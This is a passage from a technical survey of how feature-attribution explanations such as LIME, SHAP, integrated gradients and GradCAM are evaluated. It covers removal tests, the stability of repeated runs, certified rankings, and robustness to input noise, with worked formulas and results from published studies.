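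They called a text out-of-distribution if the tested model found it less likely than 99 percent of the original texts. On short film reviews, they compared two versions of Gemma-2b, a small language model. For the general-purpose version, 93 to 99 percent of texts with a mask symbol were out-of-distribution, compared with 1 to 11 percent of the rewritten ones. For the version they fine-tuned on the reviews, hardly any texts were, whichever replacement was used. This suggests that the objection matters less for fine-tuned classifiers, but the measure may also be less reliable for them, because fine-tuning can make a model worse at modelling language in general and therefore at detecting unusual text.

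For the fine-tuned model, choosing words by gradient size worked better than choosing them at random, requiring changes to 33.5 percent of the words on average instead of 44.6 percent. KernelSHAP and integrated gradients did about as well as random selection. With the general-purpose model and news articles, no method consistently beat random selection.

This test measures something slightly different from a removal test, because the second model adds new evidence as well as removing the old. Replacing "the" with "dreadful" may turn a positive review negative even though "the" had no influence on the original label. The random control reduces this problem, since the second model can also add new evidence when it replaces randomly chosen words. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh also warn that the second model may exploit shortcuts in the tested model.

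Tests can also differ in how much text they leave in place. In the soft sufficiency test that later researchers adapted from Zhao and Aletras, a word's attribution is its chance of staying in the text, so a method that scores many words highly keeps more text. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* found that on film reviews, random attributions kept 80 words on average and integrated gradients kept 18. Random attributions also had the better sufficiency score, 0.132 against 0.089.

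The paper corrects this by raising all of a method's attributions *s*ᵢ to the same power *α*, chosen so that every method keeps the same expected share *π* of the *m* words:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi$$

For example, attributions of 0.81, 0.49 and 0.04 keep 1.34 of three words on average. Raising them to the power of one half gives 0.9, 0.7 and 0.2, which keep 1.8 words on average and stay in the same order. After this correction, random attributions had the lowest average sufficiency score on both language models in the main comparison, but they still beat three of the eight real methods in the comprehensiveness test on Llama. The correction equalizes how much information the methods keep, but it doesn't make the altered inputs natural, because the test still sets the internal vectors of the removed words to zero.

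### Which model a result describes

A bank that has to justify a refused payment needs an explanation of the detector that refused it. The designs differ in how close they come to that model:

| Design | Model tested | Main remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Masking with one replacement | The model in use | Confusion may have caused the change |
| Masking with several replacements and random controls | The model in use | Results may conflict, and all replacements may confuse the model |
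| ROAD | The model in use | Filled gaps may still look unnatural, and blurriness affects the score |
| Fluent replacement text | The model in use | The new words may have caused the change |
| Fine-tuning on random masks | A close relative | The relative may rely on other features |
| ROAR | New models trained on masked data | Masks may reveal the class, and redundant features may hide a good explanation |

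ROAR is therefore useful for finding where a data set holds information about its classes, but it can't show that a particular detector used that information. When researchers can't change a model, for example because a company offers it only through an online service, the practical choice is again to try several replacements, each with its own random control. If an explanation beats the control under all of them, its success is less likely to come from the model's confusion over unfamiliar inputs.

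Someone with access to the model's weights can also fine-tune a copy on random masks and compare it with the original, as Hesse and colleagues did. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) requires a faithful attribution to correctly predict what happens when someone alters the input. It also requires the alterations to be valid, which for masking means that the model was trained on masked text. If a developer includes random masks in training from the start, the model in use meets the second condition, and the developer can run removal tests on it directly instead of on a fine-tuned copy.

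## Repeated runs: whether the same prediction gets the same explanation

A removal test usually scores the explanation from a single run. If a second run on the same input ranks different features first, the tester masks different features and may get a different flip rate. A useful first check is therefore how much the explanation changes between runs on the same model and input.

### What changes between runs

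LIME's random copies of the input differ from run to run, and feature selection can magnify the difference. LIME often chooses features with the lasso, a regression method that adds them one at a time, each time taking the one most correlated with what the formula doesn't yet account for. When two candidates are nearly tied, the random copies determine which enters first, as Zhou, Hooker and Wang showed in *S-LIME* (2021).

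With KernelSHAP, both the sampled feature subsets and the background data can vary between runs. The fraud detector has only eight subsets, so KernelSHAP can use all of them, and only the background varies. For the example payment, the training averages gave *b* a contribution of 0.2 and *c* 0.45. If each run draws a background of ten payments, about 3 percent of runs rank *b* above *c*, and another 3 percent produce a tie. With 100 payments, reversals and ties almost never happen.

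A seed is the number that starts a random number generator, and reusing it should reproduce the same draws. But *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that KernelSHAP's seed setting did not control all the randomness when the method sampled subsets.

Changing the settings, such as the number of copies, is different from repeating a run. In *A Survey on the Robustness of Feature Importance and Counterfactual Explanations*, Mishra, Dutta and colleagues (2023) treat changes to the settings as a separate category, alongside changes to the input and to the model. They note that some researchers call this sensitivity to settings "stability" too.

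### How to score agreement

The most common measure compares the sets of top-k features from two runs. The Jaccard index divides the number of features in both sets by the number in either:

$$J(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

If one run returns country, online and night and another returns country, online and amount, the sets share two of the four distinct features, so the index is 0.5. The index ignores order within the sets, so Zhou and colleagues compute it separately for the top feature, the top two and so on up to the top five.

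Rank correlation uses the whole order. Spearman's coefficient *ρ* is 1 when two runs rank all features identically and −1 when one ranking reverses the other. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) averages it over all pairs of *R* LIME runs:

$$\frac{2}{R(R-1)}\sum_{a<b}\rho\big(\xi^{(a)},\xi^{(b)}\big)$$

where *ξ*⁽ᵃ⁾ is the list of attributions from run *a*. A swap at the bottom of the ranking lowers this score as much as a swap at the top, although most users only read the top.

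A third approach measures the spread of each feature's score across runs. *A Novel Metric for Evaluating the Stability of XAI Explanations* (Gawantka, Just and colleagues, 2024) computes the standard deviation *σ* over *c* runs and a 95 percent confidence interval for the mean, which is the mean ± 1.96*σ*/√*c*. The interval describes the average of all the runs, so it shrinks as *c* grows. With a standard deviation of 0.10 and 100 runs, it extends only about 0.02 either way, but the score from a single run still has a typical error of 0.10.

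Visani, Bagli and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical stability indices for LIME*, propose two indices for LIME, both expressed as percentages. The Variables Stability Index (VSI) measures whether repeated runs select the same features. If *m* runs each select *p* features, and *F*ₐ is the set from run *a*, then

$$\mathrm{VSI}=\frac{2}{m(m-1)}\sum_{a<b}\frac{|F_a\cap F_b|}{p}$$

The two sets in the example above share two of three features, which gives a VSI of 67 percent. A VSI well above zero can still be low, because random selections also overlap. Visani and colleagues' case study selects 7 of 20 features, and two random selections of that size would share 2.45 features on average, for a VSI of 35 percent.

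Each run gives every selected feature a coefficient with a 95 percent confidence interval. The Coefficients Stability Index (CSI) is the share of pairs of runs whose intervals for a feature overlap, averaged over the features. If two runs estimate the same quantity and their intervals are accurate, the intervals overlap about 99 percent of the time, however wide they are. The CSI can therefore be high even when the coefficients vary a lot, so a high value is weaker evidence of reliable coefficients than Visani and colleagues suggest. A low value is more informative, because it shows that the coefficients differ by more than their estimated sampling error would explain.

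In the case study, Visani and colleagues ran LIME ten times on a model trained on Italian loan data to predict defaults. The explanations of a customer's "good payer" prediction were consistent with one choice of settings but different on each run with another. Computing both indices took 10 to 12 seconds on a laptop, so computing time is no reason to skip the check.

### Why features with close scores swap places

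Suppose two features have true scores of 0.30 and 0.25, and each run estimates both with independent, normally distributed errors of standard deviation 0.10. The estimated difference then has a mean of 0.05 and a standard deviation of √(0.10² + 0.10²) = 0.141. The features appear in the wrong order when this difference is negative:

$$P(\text{swap})=\Phi\!\left(-\frac{0.05}{0.141}\right)\approx 0.36$$

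where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The order is wrong in about 36 percent of runs, and two runs disagree with each other about 46 percent of the time, barely less often than if a coin toss had decided the order.

Sampling error falls with the square root of the number of samples, so taking a hundred times as many samples reduces it to 0.01. The features then swap order in only about one run in 5,000. But if their true scores were 0.30 and 0.295, the same increase would only reduce the swap rate to 36 percent. Instability depends on the gap between scores as well as on the error, and exactly tied features have no correct order, however many samples are taken.

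### What happens in practice

Early experiments with LIME found large differences between runs, but they used few inputs. In *DLIME*, Zafar and Khan (2019) ran LIME ten times on one patient from each of three medical data sets, with 5,000 copies per run. The average Jaccard distance (one minus the Jaccard index) was 9 to 18 percent for random forests and 39 to 58 percent for neural networks.

Zhou and colleagues ran LIME 20 times, using 1,000 perturbed copies of the input each time. For a random forest that classified breast tumors, every run named the same top two features, but only 61 percent of pairs of runs agreed on which came first, as would happen if 15 runs ranked one feature first and 5 ranked the other first. For a network that predicted sepsis from 25 measurements over 24 hours (600 inputs), the average Jaccard index between the top *k* features of different runs was between 0.17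 and 0.37 for every *k* from 1 to 5.

LIME's stability also depends on the model. *Causal Explanations of Process Monitor Predictions* (2026) computed VSI scores for LIME on several data sets with two types of classifier. The scores for the two classifiers correlated at 0.43, so LIME's stability with one only weakly predicted its stability with the other.

The largest of these experiments concerns SHAP. Hwang and colleagues explained every test input five times without changing the model, drawing a new background of 100 training examples each time. The table gives their results for KernelSHAP on a transformer, as percentages of all pairs of runs:

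| Data set | Test inputs | Features | Top feature differed | Top-three set differed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 198 | 16 | 4.4% | 28% |
| Diabetes | 79 | 8 | 5.9% | 30% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 9,000 | 10 | 42.9% | 49% |

The model gave one German Credit applicant a 94 percent probability of being a bad risk. One run ranked credit amount, existing credits and loan duration highest, while another ranked savings, checking account and credit history highest. A bank that sent the applicant its three main reasons could have sent either list. This case is extreme, since the median applicant had three features that reached the top three in at least four of the five runs.

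On Give Me Some Credit, the sampled backgrounds probably caused nearly all of the variation, because KernelSHAP could evaluate all 1,024 subsets of the ten features. German Credit has 65,536 subsets, so KernelSHAP had to sample them. When Hwang and colleagues used the entire training set as the background, disagreement on Diabetes disappeared, but on German Credit the neural networks' top-three sets still differed in about 9 to 13 percent of pairs. Subset sampling is the likely source of the remaining disagreement.

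Confident predictions did not always get stable explanations. On the Give Me Some Credit dataset, where under 7 percent of customers default, several models' explanations varied more for confident predictions than for uncertain ones. Hwang and colleagues suggest that the attributions are so small and close together that slight errors change their order.

Whether repeated explanations count as stable also depends on the measure. By Euclidean distance, the square root of the summed squared differences between scores, almost no pair of runs differed more than a random baseline, even where half of the top-three sets changed. In the two-feature example, a run that gives 0.25 and 0.30 instead of 0.30 and 0.25 is only 0.07 away, but it reverses the ranking.

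*Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* reports more favorable results for SHAP. It ran each method 50 times on 50 inputs from each of four data sets, then counted how many top features had score distributions that barely overlapped. For a random forest, SHAP did at least as well as LIME on 74 to 100 percent of inputs, and on two data sets its scores were practically identical across runs. The experiment appears to have used the same background data in every run, which would remove the variation that Hwang and colleagues measured. SHAP can therefore look almost deterministic or quite unstable, depending on what the tester holds fixed.

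Variation between reruns can also serve as a baseline for other comparisons. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) studies how LIME explanations change when numerical features are grouped into ranges. It first measures how much the explanations vary between seeds with 5,000 copies, then uses this "seed-noise floor" to judge the other changes.

### Rerunning the method and retraining the model

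If an explanation changes after a developer retrains the model, the explanation method may not be at fault, because the new model may use different features. Hwang and colleagues measured the effect of retraining by changing only the training seed, and the effect of rerunning the explanation method by changing only the background sample. Retraining generally changed explanations more on the two small data sets, German Credit and Diabetes. Rerunning changed them more on the two large ones, Give Me Some Credit and a census data set on income.

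A test that retrains the model and reruns the explanation at the same time can't separate variation caused by retraining from variation caused by the explanation method's random sampling. The two need different remedies, because taking more samples makes the explanation of a single model more repeatable but doesn't remove differences between models.

### More samples and better backgrounds

The simplest remedy is to sample more, and Goldwasser and Hooker (2024), in *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings*, give a formula for how much more. To distinguish features *i* and *j* at significance level *α*, each needs about

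$$n'=\left(\frac{Z_{1-\alpha/2}}{\hat\phi_i-\hat\phi_j}\right)^{2}\big(\tilde\sigma_i^2+\tilde\sigma_j^2\big)$$

samples, where the *φ̂* are the estimated scores, the *σ̃* are the standard deviations of single samples, and *Z* is 1.96 for *α* = 5 percent. Suppose the error of 0.10 in the earlier example came from averaging 100 samples, so that a single sample has a standard deviation of 1. A gap of 0.05 then requires about 3,100 samples per feature, and a gap of 0.01 about 77,000.

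LIME's coefficients also stabilize as the number of copies grows, but the proofs are of little practical help in choosing how many to use. *What does LIME really see in images?* (2021) gives a sufficient number that grows with the seventh power of the number of features, while *GLIME* (2023) gives one that grows at least sixteenfold with each extra feature. Neither is the minimum that LIME needs. Both also rise steeply when LIME uses a narrower neighborhood around the input.

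Widening the neighborhood makes LIME more stable, but the linear formula then covers a larger region and may fit the model less well near the input. *OptiLIME* (2020) looks for the most stable setting that still gives an adequate local fit.

SHAP's explanations differ less between runs when it uses a larger background set. On Give Me Some Credit, increasing the set from 100 to 1,600 examples reduced the share of differing top-three sets from 49 to 19 percent. This takes a lot of computing time, since a single run over the 9,000 test inputs took about 24 hours on a graphics processor even with 100 examples. Choosing the 100 examples with a method that compresses the training data reduced disagreement about the top feature from 42.9 to 32.0 percent.

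### Deterministic variants

Zafar and Khan's DLIME removes the random copies. It sorts the training data into clusters, finds the cluster closest to the input and fits the linear formula to the real examples in that cluster. Ten runs gave a Jaccard distance of zero in every case because nothing in the procedure is random.

DLIME's drawback is a coarser neighborhood. Zafar and Khan used only two clusters for each data set, and one data set had just 80 patients, so DLIME had at most a few dozen examples there, compared with LIME's 5,000. They acknowledge that small data sets may reduce local accuracy, but their experiments measured only repeatability. Visani and colleagues also warn that the formula may fit the model badly where training examples are sparse. DLIME requires access to the training data, too, which an outside auditor may not have.

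### Intervals and certified rankings

A developer can report how much an explanation varies between runs. For the loan applicant with the conflicting explanations, Hwang and colleagues list each feature's median attribution, its range and how often it reached the top three. Credit amount, for example, had attributions from 0.018 to 0.088 and ranks from first to sixth. Five runs take five times as much computation as one, and the applicant gets a less definite answer, but a single list would have made the explanation look more certain than it was.

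Other methods test a ranking before reporting it. Each time LIME selects a feature, S-LIME checks whether the leading candidate is ahead of the runner-up by more than sampling error would explain. If not, it draws more copies and starts again, up to a limit. On the sepsis network, this raised the average Jaccard index to between 0.78 and 1.0, with up to 100,000 copies instead of 1,000. S-LIME doesn't correct for the number of comparisons it makes, so its significance level isn't guaranteed to hold for the whole list.

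Goldwasser and Hooker's tests do offer such a guarantee, provided that the estimates are unbiased, roughly normal and independent. Their basic procedure tests whether the top feature really beats all the others, then whether the second beats those below it, and stops at the first failure. Sampling until the test succeeds would produce too many false successes, because each repeat of the test is another chance to pass by luck. Their SPRT-SHAP algorithm therefore uses a stricter test that remains valid however often it is repeated. Their StableSHAP algorithm discards the old samples for any pair it couldn't separate and draws new ones, which concentrates the sampling on features with similar scores.

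The tests covered neural networks for five data sets, with 30 inputs each and 50 runs per input. When the methods certified a ranking or a set of top features, the error rate stayed within the chosen limit, but they could often certify little. With ordinary SHAP estimates on German Credit, the basic procedure couldn't confirm even the top feature at the 5 percent level for more than a quarter of the inputs. SPRT-SHAP certified the set of top five features in all ten of its settings, but their order in only one.

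A feature can fail certification even if its rank stays the same in most runs. One that ranks first in nine out of ten runs can still fail a test at the 5 percent level. A certificate covers only the ranking that unlimited sampling would produce for the same model and background, and doesn't show whether that background was a sensible choice.

### Why a repeatable explanation can still be wrong

The error of an estimated score *φ̂* has two parts:

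$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat\phi-\phi)^2\big]=\big(\mathbb{E}[\hat\phi]-\phi\big)^2+\mathrm{Var}(\hat\phi)$$

The first part, the squared bias, is the squared distance between the average over many runs and the true score *φ*. The second is the variation between runs, and repeated runs reveal only this part. A constant explanation, such as an alphabetical list of the features, therefore gets a perfect stability score. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* acknowledges that its own measure has this limitation, since it gives the maximum score to any set of distinct constants.

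Fixing the seed has the same effect on the measurement. In the two-feature example, about 36 percent of seeds put the features in the wrong order, and a developer who fixes one of those seeds gets the same wrong order every time. Fixing the seed is still good practice for an audit because it lets others reproduce the result. But it provides no evidence of stability, and it lets a developer try several seeds and keep the most convenient explanation.

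A common way to shrink SHAP's background data is to replace the training data with 100 cluster centers, using the K-Means algorithm. Hwang and colleagues found that this greatly reduced the variation between runs, so a tester who looked only at repeatability would have preferred it to ordinary random backgrounds. But for a decision tree on Give Me Some Credit, 89 percent of the resulting top-three sets differed from those that KernelSHAP gave with the full training data, compared with 6 percent for random backgrounds. The explanations differed because the cluster centers change what SHAP compares each prediction against.

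## Noise experiments: whether explanations survive small changes to the input

Data often contains small errors, such as a rounded income on a loan application, grain in a photograph or a mistyped word in a review. If such an error leaves the prediction the same but changes the top reason in the explanation, a user can't tell which reason to believe. Researchers test for this by explaining an input and a slightly altered copy of it, then comparing the two explanations.

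For LIME and other methods that draw random samples, only the change that exceeds the variation between repeated runs counts.

### Measuring how far an explanation moves

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, divide the change in the explanation by the change in the input and look for the largest ratio nearby. Their measure is the local Lipschitz estimate:

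$$\hat L(x)=\max_{\|x'-x\|\le\epsilon}\frac{\|E(x)-E(x')\|}{\|x-x'\|}$$

where *E*(*x*) is the explanation of input *x*, and *ε* limits how far the altered input *x′* may lie from the original. A value of 5 means that somewhere nearby the explanation moves five times as far as the input. No value is good or bad in itself, so they use the estimate only to compare methods. Categories can't change by a small amount, so for categorical data they compare real test inputs that lie close together.

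In one example, an image network labeled a photograph "bull mastiff" with a probability of 0.7308. After a change that a person could hardly see, the probability was 0.7307, yet the gradient explanation looked very different. Methods that run the model on altered copies of the input, such as LIME, generally did worse than gradient methods. Random sampling may account for part of this, because the score divides the difference between two explanations by the distance between their inputs, and a tiny distance magnifies any difference between runs. If two LIME explanations differ by 0.1 from sampling alone and the inputs differ by 0.001, the ratio is 100.

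*On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations* (Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues, 2019) introduced max-sensitivity, the largest change in the explanation within a distance *r* of the input. Unlike the local Lipschitz estimate, it does not divide the change in the explanation by the change in the input. It can never exceed *r* times the Lipschitz estimate for the same neighborhood. Both measures depend on the units of the explanation, so a method that reported its attributions in percent instead of fractions would score 100 times worse.

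Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, avoid this problem by using relative changes. Their relative input stability is

$$\mathrm{RIS}(x)=\max_{x'}\frac{\left\|\dfrac{E(x)-E(x')}{E(x)}\right\|}{\max\left(\left\|\dfrac{x-x'}{x}\right\|,\ \epsilon_{\min}\right)}$$

The inner divisions are done feature by feature, *x′* ranges over nearby inputs with the same label, and the small constant *ε*ₘᵢₙ keeps the denominator above zero. Despite the name, a high value means an unstable explanation. The formula is undefined when an attribution is zero, which is common. For example, integrated gradients with a zero baseline assigns zero attribution to every feature whose value is zero. The formula also counts a rise in attribution from 0.001 to 0.002 as much as a rise from 0.3 to 0.6.

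### When the model itself changes its reasons

The model *f* = max(*x*₁, *x*₂) outputs the larger of two numbers. At (1.00, 0.99) the output is 1.00 and depends only on *x*₁, so the gradient is (1, 0). At (0.99, 1.00) the output is still 1.00 but depends only on *x*₂, so the gradient is (0, 1). The input has moved by 0.014 and the gradient explanation by 1.41, a ratio of 100. This change in the explanation is correct, because the model switched from one number to the other.

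Other methods describe the same switch less abruptly:

| Explanation | At (1.00, 0.99) | At (0.99, 1.00) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 100 |
| SmoothGrad, noise of 0.1 | (0.528, 0.472) | (0.472, 0.528) | 5.6 |
| Exact Shapley values, zero baseline | (0.505, 0.495) | (0.495, 0.505) | 1 |

The gradient describes how a tiny change to each number would affect the output. The Shapley values divide the credit between two numbers, each of which would almost have been enough on its own. Both describe the model correctly, so their ratios of 100 and 1 are no evidence that one method is better.

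The central dispute about noise experiments is whether an unstable explanation is the fault of the method or an accurate account of a model whose output changes sharply with small changes to the input. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola think the answer depends on what the explanation is for. Someone debugging a model needs to see every influence on the output, including erratic ones. But someone who wants to understand the subject the model has learned about needs to know which features it uses consistently, so the explanation may have to be more stable than the model.

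Agarwal and colleagues argue that an explanation should change wherever the model's behavior does. They therefore add two versions of their measure. One divides by the change in the model's output scores, and the other by the change in its hidden layers. They computed all three versions for 100 test inputs from data sets on credit, bail and income, with 50 noisy copies of each input. No explanation method was completely stable, and SmoothGrad did best on the two new versions.

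The version that divides by the change in output fails on the max function. The output doesn't change, so the denominator shrinks to *ε*ₘᵢₙ and the score penalizes the gradient very heavily for changing correctly. Dividing by the change in the hidden layers is more promising, because a network can reach the same output through different internal computations, but it requires access to those layers.

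Smoothing makes explanations more stable without changing the model. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) proves that SmoothGrad and a variant of LIME have a finite Lipschitz constant, which limits how much an explanation can change when the input changes slightly. The guarantee is weaker for models with steep gradients and stronger when the method averages over more noise. Yeh and colleagues show that moderate smoothing can also improve fidelity, measured by how well an attribution predicts the change in output after a large alteration to the input.

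However, smoothing can reduce fidelity at the input itself. At (1.00, 0.99), SmoothGrad gives *x*₂ almost half the credit, although a tiny change to *x*₂ would not change the model's output. Sarpong and Commey see the real tension as between fidelity at the input itself and fidelity averaged over nearby inputs.

### Keeping only pairs with the same label

Researchers can reduce the model's influence on the result by discarding every pair in which the label changed. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar (2026) require this in their test, *Feature Attribution Stability Suite* (FASS). Agarwal and colleagues' formulas already contain this condition, but FASS also reports how many pairs remain.

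One study tested four explanation methods on four image networks, using about 70,000 images from ImageNet, CIFAR-10 and COCO (a collection of everyday scenes). Each image was altered in five ways: rotating it by 15 degrees, shifting it by 20 pixels, brightening it by half, adding random noise and compressing it heavily. On average, 34.5 percent of pairs of original and altered images kept the same label after the noise and 30.9 percent after the rotation. Only 1.0 percent did after compression, 0.8 percent after brightening and 0.1 percent after the shift. Without the filter that removed pairs whose label changed, most comparisons would have been between explanations of different labels.

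The set-up probably explains much of this loss, because only ImageNet matched the data the networks were trained on. For CIFAR-10, Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar enlarged tiny photographs and kept the thousand ImageNet classes. For COCO, they attached a new output layer that they apparently never trained. The published rates are also inconsistent. The five rates above average 13.5 percent, while the rates for the three collections (63.3, 11.5 and 28.9 percent) average 34.6 percent, although both sets should cover the same experiments.

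FASS splits the score three ways. Structural similarity compares local patterns in the two attribution maps, rank correlation compares the order of all the values, and the Jaccard index compares the top 100 of about 150,000 values. The results for ImageNet were:

| Method | Structural similarity | Rank score | Top-100 overlap | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradCAM | 0.885 | 0.966 | 0.314 | 0.722 |
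| Integrated gradients | 0.706 | 0.603 | 0.060 | 0.457 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.681 | 0.570 | 0.037 | 0.429 |
| LIME | 0.342 | 0.582 | 0.072 | 0.332 |

The separate scores show large differences that the average hides. For integrated gradients, the overall pattern of the map survived fairly well, but an overlap of 0.060 means only about 11 of the top 100 values stayed in the top 100. The rank scores look better than they are because FASS rescales the correlation so that 0.5 means no relationship. LIME's 0.582 corresponds to a correlation of 0.16, which hardly supports the conclusion that its ranking was comparatively well preserved.

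GradCAM had the highest average stability for every network on every dataset. Its maps start as a coarse grid, often 7 by 7 cells, which the software enlarges to the size of the image, so the effects of small input changes tend to disappear within a cell. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar stress that this stability is not evidence of fidelity.

The FASS study also concludes that geometric changes disturb explanations more than noise or brightness changes do, with average scores of 0.497 for geometric changes and 0.557 for the others. But when a picture of a dog is rotated, a correct attribution map should rotate with it. FASS compares the maps pixel by pixel, apparently without rotating them back, so even a perfect explanation would lose points. Each alteration also leaves a different set of surviving images, so the two averages are not based on the same set of photographs.

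### Requiring a similar score as well

Two inputs can share a label even if the model is far more confident about one of them. Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness*, therefore count inputs as similar only if the score of the predicted class is also close. They argue that the robustness of an explanation method should be independent of the model's own robustness. Their measure is the average distance between explanations over such inputs:

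$$\mathrm{OSR}(x)=\mathbb{E}\,\|E(x)-E(x')\|,\qquad |F_y(x)-F_y(x')|\le\delta,\ \ \|x-x'\|\le\rho$$

Here *F*ᵧ is the model's score for the predicted class *y*, and *δ* and *ρ* are the permitted differences in score and input. Ordinary noise rarely produces suitable inputs. In one example, noise of at most 0.05 per pixel changed the label of about half the copies, and noise of at most 0.06 changed it for 85 percent. Kiourti and colleagues instead train a small image generator for each input to produce near-copies with a similar score.

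The test of the measure used a good and a bad network trained on each of three image collections. On CIFAR-10, the two networks were 83.9 and 56.9 percent accurate. An older sensitivity measure ranked the explanation methods differently for the two networks. It put integrated gradients last on the good CIFAR-10 network but fourth on the bad one. The new measure ranked the methods in the same order on both networks in every collection.

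We would expect a consistent order if the measure had removed the model's influence, but the order could have a simpler cause. The formula uses raw distances, so methods that produce large numbers get worse scores on any network. The limit on the score was also loose, so the requirement that the label stay the same probably did much of the filtering. In the published examples *δ* was 5, which is more than the fraud detector's whole range from −2 to 2.5, though scores of different models aren't directly comparable.

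FASS and the new measure would both still penalize the gradient in the max example. The output is 1.00 at both points, so the pair passes any test of similar outputs, and the correct change in the explanation counts as a fault. Filtering by output removes only cases in which the output changed, so it misses those in which the model computed the same output in a different way.

### Small shifts that look like large changes

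The way testers compare explanations can also exaggerate instability. If every important pixel in a map moves one position to the right, a person sees the same map, but the overlap of the top-k pixels can fall sharply. Kamath, Mittal and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Robustness of Model Attributions*, therefore count a pixel as preserved if a new top pixel lies close to it:

$$\frac{|S_k\cap N_w(T_k)|}{k}$$

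*S*ₖ and *T*ₖ are the sets of top-k pixels before and after the change, and *N*_w(*T*ₖ) contains every pixel within *w* rows and columns of a pixel in *T*ₖ. With *w* = 0, the formula gives the ordinary overlap. They also use the formula with the two sets swapped.

Researchers searched for changes that would disturb integrated gradients on two collections of small images, one of handwritten digits and one of clothing. The ordinary overlap between explanations before and after the change fell to about 40 percent, but with a tolerance of one pixel it stayed above 90 percent. On ImageNet, they used random noise and a tolerance of three pixels. The tolerance raised the overlap from 26 to 71 percent for integrated gradients and from 38 to 79 percent for plain gradients.

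Part of this increase is automatic. The test used the top 100 of the 784 pixels in each digit image. Two random selections of that size would overlap by about 13 percent without the tolerance and 69 percent with it. For 1,000 pixels in an ImageNet picture of the usual 224 by 224 pixels, the figures are 2 and about 62 percent. Real attributions aren't scattered at random, so these are only rough guides to the chance level. Still, a tolerant measure needs a random control as much as a label-flip test does. Kamath and colleagues are right that the ordinary overlap drops too much under harmless shifts, but their figures don't show how robust the explanations are.

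They also asked people to compare maps from before and after a change, and report that 70 percent of the responses agreed with the tolerant measure. The coding favored that result because it counted a response as agreement if the person found the maps the same, found them different but both related to the image, or preferred the map of the altered image. Only a preference for the original map counted in favor of the ordinary overlap.

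### How often the top word changes

*Robust Explanations for User Trust in Enterprise NLP Systems* applies a noise test to text classifiers. It compares two older, smaller language models, BERT and RoBERTa, with four newer ones from the Qwen and Llama families, which have 7 to 70 billion parameters. The explanation method removes each word in turn and measures how far the probability of the predicted label falls. The test then alters the text by swapping or deleting characters, replacing words with synonyms, deleting or shuffling words, or translating the text into German and back. It used 200 texts from each of three collections, for a total of 64,800 cases.

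The top word changed in 47.0 percent of cases for the two smaller models and in 12.5 percent for the four larger ones. The kind of alteration made a large difference:

| Alteration | BERT and RoBERTa | Qwen and Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting words | 83.4% | 19.8% |
| Shuffling words | 69.2% | 22.1% |
| Synonyms or back-translation | about 3% | about 2% |

The gap remains among texts whose predicted label stayed the same. Among those texts, the top word changed in 47.1 percent of cases for BERT and 46.5 percent for RoBERTa, compared with 7.5 to 13.3 percent for the larger models.

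Several features of the test may have widened the gap or inflated the rates. The published formula compares the position of the top word, so if the test follows it literally, deleting or moving an earlier word counts as a change even when the same word still ranks highest. Some changes are also unavoidable, because the test deletes 5, 10 or 20 percent of the words and so removes the top word itself in up to 12 percent of cases on average.

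The test breaks ties by choosing the leftmost word. If a very confident model's probability stays the same whichever word is removed, the test chooses the first word both before and after the input is changed, and the explanation counts as stable. RoBERTa kept its label in 100.0 percent of cases, even after heavy deletion and shuffling. A classifier that gave every text the same label would do that too, and the study reports no accuracies that would rule it out. The larger models may well have steadier explanations, but these results can't show whether the difference comes from their size, their design or how the test handles them.

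### Customer data with and without rebalancing

Văduva, Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Measuring the Fragility of Trust*, look at business data, where users mostly read the top few reasons. Their Credibility Index via Explanation Stability (CIES) gives those reasons more weight:

$$\mathrm{CIES}(x)=\max\left(0,\ 1-\frac{\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_j w_j\,|\phi_j(x)-\phi_j(x'_k)|}{\sum_j w_j\,|\phi_j(x)|}\right),\qquad w_j\propto\frac{1}{\text{rank of }j}$$

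where *φ*ⱼ is the attribution of feature *j*, and the *x′*ₖ are *K* noisy copies of the input. A score of 1 means that the explanation never moved. With the fraud detector's attributions of 3, 1 and 0.5, an average change of 0.3 in the top attribution lowers the score to 0.92, while the same change in the bottom one lowers it only to 0.97.

CIES measures how far the attributions move, so it can stay high when their order changes. In the max example, CIES is 0.98 when the Shapley values go from (0.505, 0.495) to (0.495, 0.505), even though the top feature has changed. A test that counts changes in the top feature would score this change as a complete failure.

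Văduva and colleagues applied CIES to SHAP explanations of four kinds of tree-based model. For each of 100 test cases, they made 20 copies with 3 percent noise. The data sets covered customers who cancel a phone contract, credit risk, and employees who resign. They trained each model twice, once on the raw data and once after rebalancing with SMOTE, which adds artificial examples of the rarer class.

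Rebalancing lowered the average score in nine of the twelve comparisons. The effect was largest for resignations, the most imbalanced data set, where 16 percent of employees had left:

| Model | Raw data | Rebalanced |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.936 | 0.772 |
| XGBoost | 0.808 | 0.761 |
| LightGBM | 0.936 | 0.700 |
| CatBoost | 0.961 | 0.867 |

Văduva and colleagues describe the less stable explanations as a possible drawback of rebalancing. But the raw models' explanations may have been stable because those models detected so few resignations. The random forest was 83.7 percent accurate on the raw data, about what a model would achieve by predicting that nobody resigns. Its F1 score, which combines the share of resignations it caught with the share of its resignation predictions that were correct, was only 0.17. Rebalancing raised that to 0.33. A model that almost always gives the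 same answer is unlikely to change it when the input changes slightly, so a bank or employer shouldn't prefer that model for its stable explanations.

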